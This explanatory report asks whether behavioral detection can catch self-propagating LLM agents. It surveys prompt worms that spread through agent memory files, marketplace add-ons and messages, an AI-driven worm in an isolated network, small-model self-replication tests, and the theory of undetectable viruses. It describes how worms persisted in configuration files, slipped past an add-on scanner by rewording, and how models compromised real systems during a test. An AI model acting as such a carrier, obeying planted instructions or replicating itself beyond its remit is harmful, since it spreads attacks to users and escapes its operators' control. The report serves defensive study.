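# Can behavioral detection catch self-propagating LLM agents that never repeat a signature?

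## What is a self-propagating LLM agent, and what does it mean to have no signature?

A self-propagating LLM agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to spread from one computer or AI assistant to the next without a person directing each step. An LLM is a program that learns from text to produce more text. Researchers have built self-propagating agents in laboratories and often call them AI worms, after the computer worms that have spread over networks since the 1980s.

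Antivirus programs have traditionally recognized malware (malicious software) by its signature, a fixed pattern that every copy contains. A language model can write a different message or attack each time, so there may be no such pattern. Antivirus makers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when viruses began to change their own code from copy to copy. Part of their answer was to watch what a program did as well as examine its code. Whether this also works against LLM agents depends on what, if anything, stays the same from one copy to the next.

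### Viruses, worms and signatures

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or files without the user's consent. In a typical infection, according to Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, the user launches an infected program, the virus takes control and attaches a copy of itself to another file, and the original program then runs as normal. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, a virus needs a user to do something before it can spread, but a worm often does not. The worm that Robert Morris released on the internet in 1988 was among the first to become widely known.

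Antivirus writers often use "payload" for only the harmful part of a virus, such as the code that deletes files. With LLM agents, the word more broadly means whatever a worm delivers to its target, whether code, text or a sequence of actions.

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a string of bytes or a phrase, by which a scanner recognizes known malware. Suppose that every copy of some virus contains the words "blue kettle". A computer stores those eleven characters as eleven bytes:

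`62 6C 75 65 20 6B 65 74 74 6C 65`

The scanner moves along each file and reports a match wherever all eleven bytes occur in that order. If one copy reads "blue mettle" instead, the sixth byte is 6D rather than 6B, and the match fails even though the other ten bytes agree. The defender can loosen the pattern by putting a wildcard, which matches any byte, in the sixth place. The pattern "blue ?ettle" catches both versions, but also a harmless gardening article that mentions a blue nettle.

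### Code that changes its appearance

Encryption was one of the first disguises virus writers tried. An encrypted virus stores its main part, the body, in scrambled form, along with a short routine that unscrambles it when the infected program runs. If the key changes with each infection, the scrambled body looks different in each copy. The decryption routine has to stay unencrypted because it runs first, and in these early viruses it never changed. As Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) explains, this made detection relatively easy because a scanner could take its signature from the routine and ignore the body.

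A polymorphic virus also generates a new decryption routine for each copy. The first known example is 1260, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990. He started from the published code of an older virus, Vienna, added a cipher, and randomized the routine that undid it. Two files infected with 1260 may share no string of bytes usable as a signature. Once decrypted, though, every copy has the same body and behaves the same way, infecting .COM files, a type of program file. Scanners could therefore run a suspect file in a simulated computer until the body appeared, then look for the signature there.

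A metamorphic virus has no constant body to uncover, because it rewrites all of its code in each copy while keeping its function, for instance by reordering instructions or replacing one with another that has the same effect. Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* (2001) that a snapshot taken at some moment while a polymorphic virus is running could capture its complete decrypted body, but that there is no such moment with a complex metamorphic virus.

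The number of forms a virus can take does not reliably show how hard it is to detect. Win32/Ghost, which appeared in 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The subroutines themselves did not change, so an ordinary search string could still find the virus, as Ször and Ferrie point out.

Simile, from March 2002, was a much harder case. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) report in *Striking Similarities* that its source code was about 14,000 lines long, and that about 90% of it was the engine that rewrote the virus. The engine translated the virus into an intermediate form, rearranged it, and assembled a new version that could be longer or shorter than the last. Simile also carried a polymorphic decryption routine, so the categories overlap here. Its behavior was far more regular than its code. Each copy searched for program files to infect and looked up the same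 20 operating system functions, which it needed to replicate and display its messages. The first two variants showed one of their messages on the 17th of March, June, September and December.

### LLM agents, their tools and their memory

An LLM on its own only turns text into text. An LLM agent is a model that other software runs in a loop: the model writes a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2025, describes this as a model inside "software scaffolding" that lets it use tools. Each request to a tool is a tool call, with a name, arguments and a response. A call to a file-reading tool might have "notes.txt" as its argument and the file's text as its response. NIST's list includes tools for searching the internet, doing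 calculations, running code, logging in to accounts, making phone calls and dealing with other agents.

Many agents also have persistent memory. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe a typical personal assistant with a working folder of notes, memory files and lists of scheduled tasks. The software loads some of these files into the model's input at the start of a session or at set times, so a sentence that gets into one of the loaded files can affect what the agent does days later. These agents often read and post in shared channels such as Slack or Discord, which other people's agents may also read.

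Text can be dangerous to an agent because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. An agent that opens a web page to summarize it may find a sentence addressed to AI assistants and act on it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

### Three things that go by the name "AI worm"

A prompt worm is text that leads an agent reading it to pass it, or an equivalent, on to other agents. In Zha and Wang's general cycle, an agent reads the text in a channel or document and saves some version of it to memory. The text later re-enters the model's input, the agent sends a message containing it, and another agent reads the message. The cycle needs no flaw in conventional software, because the agent has permission to take every step. An early demonstration, Morris II, spread between email assistants, and *AgentWorm* (2026) extended the idea to agents that keep their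 state between sessions.

About 90% of the Simile virus was its rewriting engine. A prompt worm needs no such engine, because the agents that carry it summarize and paraphrase messages as part of their ordinary work. The next agent may receive what Zha and Wang call "a semantically equivalent derivative" of the original. But a paraphrase can also leave out whatever caused the text to spread, which ends that line of copies.

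An AI-driven worm, which is closer to the older meaning of the word, is malware that uses a language model to choose its attack on each machine and then installs a copy of itself there. The agent itself is the malware, whereas a prompt worm is text that passes between agents belonging to the victims. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm and released it in an isolated test network. Earlier worms arrive with a fixed set of attacks, which the paper calls "encoded logic". The new worm uses "generated logic", meaning that the model examines each machine and composes commands and scripts to suit it.

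Much of that agent stays the same from one copy to the next. Each copy in the experiment by Guan and colleagues carried the same codebase and tools, and went through the same phases of finding machines, gaining access, obtaining administrator rights and installing itself. Copies on machines without a suitable graphics processor sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. On several occasions, though, the worm modified its own code after a failed attempt.

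The term is sometimes also used for ordinary malware that uses a model to rewrite its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a script that can use Google's Gemini model to produce new versions of itself. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable and network drives, but it uses the model only to change how the script looks, not to decide where it spreads. That makes it a metamorphic program that relies on an external model for rewriting, and hardly an agent.

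PROMPTFLUX is also easier to recognize than its hourly rewriting suggests. Its request to Gemini required each new version to keep the original decoy program, the rewriting instructions and a hard-coded API key, the password-like string that gives a program access to the model. A scanner can search for a key that stays the same in every version. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not, in that form, compromise a device or network. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed it with several other malware families that use AI for disguise, and still called such efforts "often experimental".

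| | What changes from copy to copy | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus (1260) | The decryption routine and the encrypted bytes | The decrypted body and everything it does |
| Metamorphic virus (Simile) | The whole body, including the rewriting engine | The function: what it infects, which system functions it needs, when it shows its messages |
| Prompt worm | The wording, and the file or message that carries it | The effect on an agent that reads it, which is to pass it on |
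| AI-driven worm | The weakness it uses on each machine, and the commands and scripts | Most of the surrounding program, the tools and the order of phases |
| Malware that asks a model to rewrite its code (PROMPTFLUX) | The source code | The decoy, the API key, the rewriting instructions and the need to contact a model |

### "Never repeats a signature" as a limiting case

A useful signature has to occur in every copy of the malware and almost nowhere else. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on an unmodified, publicly available model. The model's files are the same wherever it runs, but a scanner that searched for them would also flag everyone who uses the model legitimately.

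An agent that never repeats a signature is therefore best understood as the end of a scale, where copies share no string that would distinguish them from harmless material. No program in the table reaches that point. Copies of PROMPTFLUX share a key, and copies of the AI-driven worm share a codebase, though an attacker could in principle vary the codebase by the older polymorphic or metamorphic methods. Prompt worms come closest, since they can consist entirely of text, and the agents that carry the text reword it.

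Even a worm at the far end of the scale would show some regularity, because any worm has to reach a target, affect it and move on to another. Guan and colleagues report that their prototype behaved in consistent, detectable ways across the network although it had no fixed exploit. They add that this was partly because they had left out any means of concealment, and that a future attacker might not leave the same traces.

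Consistent behavior helps a defender only if it is also unusual. Simile inserted its own code into other programs, which was suspicious because few legitimate programs do that. A prompt worm can spread by reading a message, saving a note and sending another message, and office assistant agents routinely take the same steps.

### How to score a detector

Because harmless and malicious behavior can look alike, any behavioral detector will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose one examines 10,000 agent sessions, of which 100 contain a real attack. The counts here are invented:

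| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Precision depends on how common attacks are among the cases examined, as well as on the detector, so more than half of the alarms can be false even with high recall and a low false positive rate.

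Many detectors score each case and let the user choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless cases score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

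AUROC gives weight to every threshold, including ones nobody would use because they would flag half of all harmless sessions. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

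## What have demonstrations and real cases left for a detector to see?

Almost everything researchers know about the traces self-propagating LLM agents leave comes from laboratory tests. The testers knew what they had released and where to look for it, and they often left out the defenses a real network would have. Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns malware that either calls a language model or spreads by itself, but not both.

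### An AI-driven worm on 33 machines

The most detailed record comes from a team led from the University of Toronto. Guan and colleagues released their AI-driven worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated the servers, workstations and connected devices of a company. Each run lasted seven days, and nobody guided the worm after its release. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest lines of copies reached seven generations. (The paper also gives the share of machines exploited as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 out of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.)

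Across all the runs, most of the worm's 954 attempts on individual machines failed. It identified the right weakness in 785, gained administrator access in 346 and replicated in 306 (32%). In 288 cases it found the weakness and chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code, for example with mismatched quotation marks. Other copies then tried the same machine again, often until one succeeded.

That is about 43 failed attempts per run, alongside 20 successful ones. Failures can help a defender because malformed requests and rejected passwords often leave log entries. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes than the one in this worm, which dates from 2025 and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

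The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm does, since a conventional worm replays a fixed attack as fast as the network allows. They expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve.

The researchers describe three regular traces:

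- Infected machines called back to the worm on non-standard ports, the numbered channels through which programs on a network communicate.
- The worm automatically added its own keys for SSH, a common system for remote login, to machines that it had entered.
- It systematically tried stolen passwords on one machine after another.

A network monitor could look for all three without knowing which weakness the worm exploited or what its commands looked like. This matters because the worm could exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. It used published advisories to attack three machines with vulnerabilities that became public only in 2026, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

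The design implies other regular patterns. Copies shared stolen passwords and divided the remaining targets among themselves. Because copies without a GPU relied on a model running on another machine, an infected printer might exchange hundreds of long messages with a GPU server, which would look odd on many company networks.

Guan and colleagues call the three traces artifacts of a limited prototype and warn that a future attacker might not leave them. That warning applies more to some traces than to others. A port number is an arbitrary choice that an attacker can change without losing anything. It is much harder, at least with present methods, for an attacker to avoid contacting new machines, taking control of them and querying a model many times for each machine.

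The experiment could not show whether existing security products would have detected the worm, because the network had no antivirus, active firewall or endpoint detection (software that watches each machine for suspicious activity). Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine. A real company would also have well-protected machines and a lot of ordinary traffic. The results suggest what a detector might look for, but they give no recall or false positive rate. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that not all experts considered the worm a reason to panic.

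The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers could not rely on the logs it produced. They confirmed each infection by probing the machines directly for running copies, administrator access and files left over from the launch. A defender who relies on an infected agent's own logs would have the same problem.

### Text that passes from agent to agent

*AgentWorm*, whose first version called the worm ClawWorm, is the fullest published test of a prompt worm. It targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads several text files of instructions at the start of each session, and the model treats anything in them as highly authoritative. An earlier worm, Morris II, spread between much simpler email assistants, and only in a simulated setting.

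The researchers tried three ways of spreading: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a message containing the instructions themselves. They combined each with three kinds of harmful task and five language models, and ran every combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text in its main configuration file, carried out the task after a restart, and included the text in a later reply to someone else.

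The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% with the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, to 84% with the most compliant, MiniMax-M2.5. Add-ons worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for links.

A separate test measured how far the worm could travel without help. The researchers started 30 infection chains for each way of spreading and followed each chain for up to five hops between agents.

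| How the worm spread | Average chain length, in hops | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on from the marketplace | 4.8 | 96% |
| Link to a web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Message that each agent wrote out again | 3.0 | 74% |

Add-ons and web pages reach each victim in the same form. A direct message passes through a language model at each hop, so its wording drifts. Text that began as a directive from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the configuration file became vaguer. If the success rates in the table held at every hop, about 82% of add-on chains (0.96⁵) and 22% of message chains (0.74⁵) would survive all five hops. The real gap may be wider, since the messages weakened as they traveled.

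This decay is a problem for any worm designed never to repeat itself, because paraphrasing does not reliably preserve a message's effect. In this experiment, changing the text helped the worm evade exact string matching but reduced how far it spread. The versions that spread furthest relied on a fixed web page or package, which a scanner could be set up to recognize.

Parts of the messages also carried over from one hop to the next. The researchers checked whether an agent had saved the worm by searching the agent's configuration file for keywords from the payload, which is a simple form of signature scanning. They already knew the keywords, an advantage that a defender facing a worm for the first time lacks.

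Thirty chains of at most five hops cannot establish how far reworded text can spread. The researchers used their most compliant model by default, so other models might have broken the chains sooner, but a more capable model might paraphrase a message many times without losing its instructions. The result does show that variation can hinder the worm, and that a defender should not assume a text can change indefinitely and still work.

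The worm left a more durable trace in the configuration file than in the messages. In all 90 infections tested, its text was still in the file after five restarts, and no agent removed it unprompted. A defender could detect that the file had changed without understanding the new text. But owners also edit these files, and agents may update them during normal work, so a change alone is weak evidence of infection.

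The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, another assistant program, which scans new add-ons with more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original versions of the harmful tasks in every attempt but passed three reworked versions without a warning. The adapted worm then succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. The rate was lower partly because the way Hermes Agent loads add-ons gave the worm fewer chances to run.

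### What stopped the text worm

*AgentWorm* reports tests of several defenses on four of the five models. The simplest was to add security advice to the agent's own instructions. Without this advice, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these models. General advice to be careful reduced the rate to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data rather than instructions reduced it to 53%. The most specific advice, never to change its own configuration files at the request of outsiders, reduced it to 37%. The warning and the worm's instructions were in the same file, and the model often followed the worm's because they were more concrete.

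OpenClaw also has built-in controls that do not rely on the model's judgment. One restricts which commands an agent may run. Another, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a disposable container, so changes to the configuration file disappear when the session ends.

| Control | Agent saved the text | Harmful task ran | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
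| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the harmful task every time, but agents saved the worm and passed it on almost as often as before. The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". A detector has to watch for the copying, because it would miss these agents if it looked only for destructive actions.

The sandbox stopped the worm completely with every model and every way of spreading. It limited the lasting changes an agent could make and did not need to recognize the worm, so rewording would not have helped the attacker. This was the clearest success in the tests, but it applies to worms that need to change a file on the host, and the researchers acknowledge that a flaw in the sandbox could let one through.

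Few users seem to have turned on either control. The researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from public GitHub pages and could analyze 82 of them. Of those 82, three restricted commands and none used the sandbox. The 36 backups of personal configurations and 14 active deployments had neither control, although 29 of the backups required a login to connect. A login does not help against this worm because it arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined. People who publish their configuration files may be less cautious than other users, so the figures could understate how common the controls are.

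Part of the reason may be inconvenience. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version of the software. Operators could also abandon a behavioral detector that often requires confirmation.

The researchers went on to model an outbreak among 40,000 agents. In their model, each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle and infects each with probability *p*, while operators find and clean a share *γ* of the infected agents. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Their equations imply that the infection dies out only if

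*γ* > *kp* / (1 + *kp*)

With five contacts and the average success rate of 63%, *kp* is 3.15, so a detector would need a recall of at least 3.15/4.15, or about 76%, in every cycle. Operators would also have to clean each infected agent it found before the next cycle began. The required recall is 67% for the most resistant model and 81% for the most compliant.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If each agent had only one contact per cycle, cleaning 39% would be enough. The model also assumes that contacts are evenly spread and, pessimistically, that cleaned agents remain as vulnerable as before. The experiments behind the success rate used channels with no people and no other conversation. In a real channel, people might notice a strange request and other messages would compete for the agent's attention, so the researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower.

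### Small models on cheap devices

Guan and colleagues' worm needed at least one powerful GPU. On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, published tests of whether an AI could spread without such hardware. They concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be "months away" from copying themselves across internet-connected consumer devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

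The conclusion rests on several separate experiments. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes one in which researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) among 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the researchers set up the boxes themselves and that the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. The test showed that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model together, but not that an AI can install itself on them.

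In a second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to install and run another small model on nine types of hardware, from small circuit boards to desktop computers, and succeeded on eight. This is hard for conventional malware, whose author has to anticipate each type of device, but an AI can read the error messages and try something else.

The third experiment came closest to a worm. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, then placed a worm on one of them and tasked it with finding the other machines, copying itself and setting up a model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

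The small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. The notes are files that pass from copy to copy, so a scanner could look for them, but their contents change as the copies learn.

No small model completed the whole process, so the "months away" claim is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman reason that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may become possible soon afterward. The forecast also assumes that success in a simplified test carries over to real devices, which is more doubtful than the assumption that the trend will continue.

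Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who doubted the result because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

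Critics also objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). This affects whether the worm counts as self-replicating. GLM-5.2 made the decisions, but it installed a different model, with only 8 billion parameters, on each machine. By the study's own findings, a model of that size could not reliably have carried on alone.

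The study concentrated on installation because, as 量子位 explains, other benchmarks had already tested whether AI can find targets and break into them. That division is reasonable, but the small models failed at combining steps they could do separately, so good results on separate tests are weak evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence. The experiments are better evidence that the remaining gap is one of reliability than that it will close by a particular date.

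If such a replicator appeared, it would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, for example, one infected device would become a million in about 60 days. A company that monitors its network would have ample time to respond, but few households keep records of what their television box sends and receives.

Other tests of replication had similar limits. Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves after some prompting, according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In May 2026, the research organization Palisade achieved an 81% success rate with an Anthropic model. Each target ran a web application with a known kind of weakness and had a GPU that could run a model, according to the website Live in the Future. Palisade had told the agents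 to replicate, and the software approved their commands automatically. These experiments show that models can replicate when someone asks them to and provides suitable targets, but they provide little evidence of how visible the activity would be on a defended network.

### Moving a model or moving a few files

What a detector can see on a network depends partly on how much data the agent has to copy to each new machine. A model's size is roughly its number of parameters times the storage each one needs. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to four bits reduces this to 4 gigabytes, which still takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 20 megabits per second.

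An agent that uses a model already available elsewhere needs to transfer far less data. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers agents that spread as the files that define them rather than as model weights. Plain English takes about six bytes per word, so 5,000 words of instructions and memories would take up about 30 kilobytes, less than many email attachments. The same connection would carry them in about a hundredth of a second.

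| | What the next machine receives | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven worm, on a machine with a suitable GPU | The worm's program and a model | Up to 80 gigabytes, the memory of the GPU |
| AI-driven worm, on other machines | The worm's program, which sends its queries elsewhere | Much smaller than a model |
| Anthropic's eight-machine test | A model with 8 billion parameters | 4 to 16 gigabytes, depending on compression |
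| Agent that spreads as files | Instructions, memories and settings | Tens of kilobytes |
| Prompt worm | A message, link or add-on | Often only a few kilobytes |

A transfer of several gigabytes to a printer or television would stand out to anyone monitoring it, but it would look routine on a machine where people regularly work with AI models. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could also download its model again from a public site instead of copying it from the last victim. The transfer would then go through a service that many people use legitimately, and a monitor could not trace the path of infection by following the large files.

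Running a model also leaves traces, because it occupies memory and keeps a processor busy. Researchers have tested this step less than the spread itself. In the main runs by Guan and colleagues, a shared pool of GPUs processed the queries, so those runs did not test whether the worm could secure its own computing power. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up a model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

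Agents that spread as files avoid the large transfer but depend on someone else's model. They need either an agent already running on the next machine or access to a commercial service, whose operator can see the requests. The files are too small to stand out by size, so the useful evidence for a defender on the network is what they cause an agent to do.

### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a self-propagating LLM agent outside a laboratory. Anthropic said in October that it had not yet seen a fully uncontrolled program that replicated autonomously, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026), a Chinese news report. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a conventional worm, because a prompt worm can spread through actions that its victims' agents are allowed to take, and few people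 may be looking for it.

The closest cases each have some of the features of a self-propagating LLM agent that never repeats a signature. PROMPTFLUX called a language model to rewrite its code, but it didn't use the model to spread, and every version kept the same access key.

The Shai-Hulud worms, by contrast, spread widely without needing a language model to make decisions. The first appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages that programmers download to use in their own software. It stole login credentials from a programmer's machine and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the programmer maintained. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that month that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. A second wave followed in November.

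Shai-Hulud was conspicuous because it acted in public. It published malicious versions of established packages where other programmers and security companies could examine them, and it posted stolen data in GitHub repositories that carried its name. The name and the code were ordinary signatures. Even if an AI had written different code for each package, observers could still have seen one account suddenly publish altered versions of many packages. But legitimate maintainers also update many packages at once, so this behavior alone would not prove an attack.

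AI agents have also taken part in real intrusions. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which the company's programming agent did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers used a commercial model, so its provider could see their requests. The Toronto worm ran on a model that anyone can download, so no provider would have been able to see its requests.

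In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised real systems during a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test environment had internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation without it, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The case did not involve a worm, and breaking into a machine is only one stage of spreading. Still, the models attacked real machines while following what they took to be legitimate instructions, so their actions would have been a better guide to the danger than their stated purpose.

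The closest reported case came on October 26, 2026. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searches for language models left open to outsiders, takes them over and recruits other agents for a cryptomining operation, which uses victims' computers to earn digital currency. This is a form of spreading, but it is self-propagation only if the agent also installs a copy of itself or passes on instructions that have the same effect. Mining leaves a trace that defenders recognize, because it keeps processors busy for long periods. An agent that recruited others and then waited would be harder to notice.

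## What does theory say about detecting programs that copy themselves?

No program can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not a virus. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this in the 1980s with a short argument that others have since extended to LLM agents. The proof concerns detectors that never make a mistake, so defenders can learn less from it than they might expect. Cohen's definition of a virus is at least as relevant to prompt worms as his proof.

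### A virus is a virus for some machine

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them so that each contains "a possibly evolved copy" of the virus. The word "evolved" allows for viruses that change form. The definition does not mention harm, and one of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses files to save disk space.

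*Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) restates the mathematical definition of a virus that Cohen published in 1989. The definition uses a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A sequence of symbols is a virus for that machine if, whenever the machine starts to process it, the machine later writes the same sequence, or another form of the same virus, elsewhere on the tape.

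A sequence can therefore be a virus on one machine and do nothing on another. Cohen proved that every finite sequence is a virus for some machine, and that on some machines no sequence is. So the symbols alone don't make a sequence a virus, a point Cohen had already made in 1987 when he wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation".

### The contradiction argument

Cohen proved that no detector can accept any program, always finish, and answer "virus" exactly when the program would infect others. His proof assumes such a detector, D, and constructs a program, C, that D must get wrong. C contains D and runs it on C, then does the opposite of what D predicts.

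| D's answer about C | What C then does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Exits without infecting anything | Not a virus |
| Not a virus | Infects another program | Virus |

D is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on how D works, so it applies to every detector. If the defender improves D to recognize C, a new program containing the improved version will defeat it too. A question is undecidable when no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in 1936 for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

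Cohen used a similar construction for viruses that rewrite themselves. In it, two forms of a virus each run a detector that checks whether they are equivalent. If the detector reports that they are, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it reports that they are not, they behave identically. The detector is wrong either way, so no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent forms of the same virus.

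### What later proofs added

In 1988, Leonard Adleman, who had suggested the name "virus" to Cohen, gave a more general mathematical definition of a virus as a function that turns any program into an infected version of it. He proved that recognizing such functions is even harder than the halting problem. Even an imaginary device that could solve the halting problem could not recognize them in every case.

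Cohen's theorem still allows each virus to have its own perfect detector, since a program that defeats one detector might be caught by another. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, described a virus that has no such detector. The virus contains a routine that decides whether it spreads, and it replaces that routine with a random program in each new copy. The random program could happen to be any detector, and that copy would spread only if the detector judged it clean, so the detector would be wrong either way. A defender could have a sample and understand it completely, yet still be unable to write an error-free detector for the virus.

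The errors might not matter, though. A detector could flag everything that resembles this virus, including copies whose routine stops them from spreading. Flagging those copies would technically be a false alarm, but Chess and White doubt that any user would object. They also admit that their virus would not be very viable.

Real scanners have an easier task than D because they look for known viruses of limited length on a known type of computer. Spinellis showed that even this task can be impractically slow when the virus changes form. The proof relies on the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with *N* variables has 2^*N* combinations, and no known method is fast for every formula.

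The virus in the proof carries a formula, a counter, and a record of whether any combination has worked so far. Each generation tests one combination and adds one to the counter. For the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", the process runs as follows:

| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Record passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | True | False | False | False |
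| 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | False | True |

A program with the counter at 4 and the record "true" could descend from the original virus only if some combination satisfies the formula. A detector that could always tell correctly and quickly whether such a program might be a descendant would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Problems this hard are called NP-complete if a correct "yes" can also be checked quickly. Detecting this family of viruses meets that condition, because it is quick to check that a given combination satisfies the formula.

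A less exact detector avoids the difficulty by ignoring the counter and the record and matching only the part of the virus that stays the same. It catches every copy in time proportional to the length of the file, but also flags some programs that could never have descended from the original. Spinellis thought users would probably accept these false alarms.

This shortcut works only if the virus has enough constant bytes to match. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would occur about four times on average if the bytes were random. A given eight-byte pattern would occur by chance on only about one such disk in a billion. As the constant part of a virus shrinks, a scanner that relies on it soon begins to flag harmless files.

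### Why imperfect detection remains possible

Cohen accepted that a defender might tolerate some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes a similar point about filters on the output of language models. If a model could produce any text, and no algorithm can decide which texts break a rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. But this sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the model may almost never produce those texts.

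For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of texts accounts for more than, say, 99.9% of the model's output. A filter that passed only the harmless texts on that list would let nothing harmful through and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. However, no general procedure can produce such a filter from every list. Attackers also choose their texts deliberately, so a low average error rate in ordinary use does not limit the damage they can do.

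### Watching a program while it runs

D has to give its answer before the program runs. A monitor observes the program as it runs, so it can stop C when C tries to infect a file, without having to predict whether C will.

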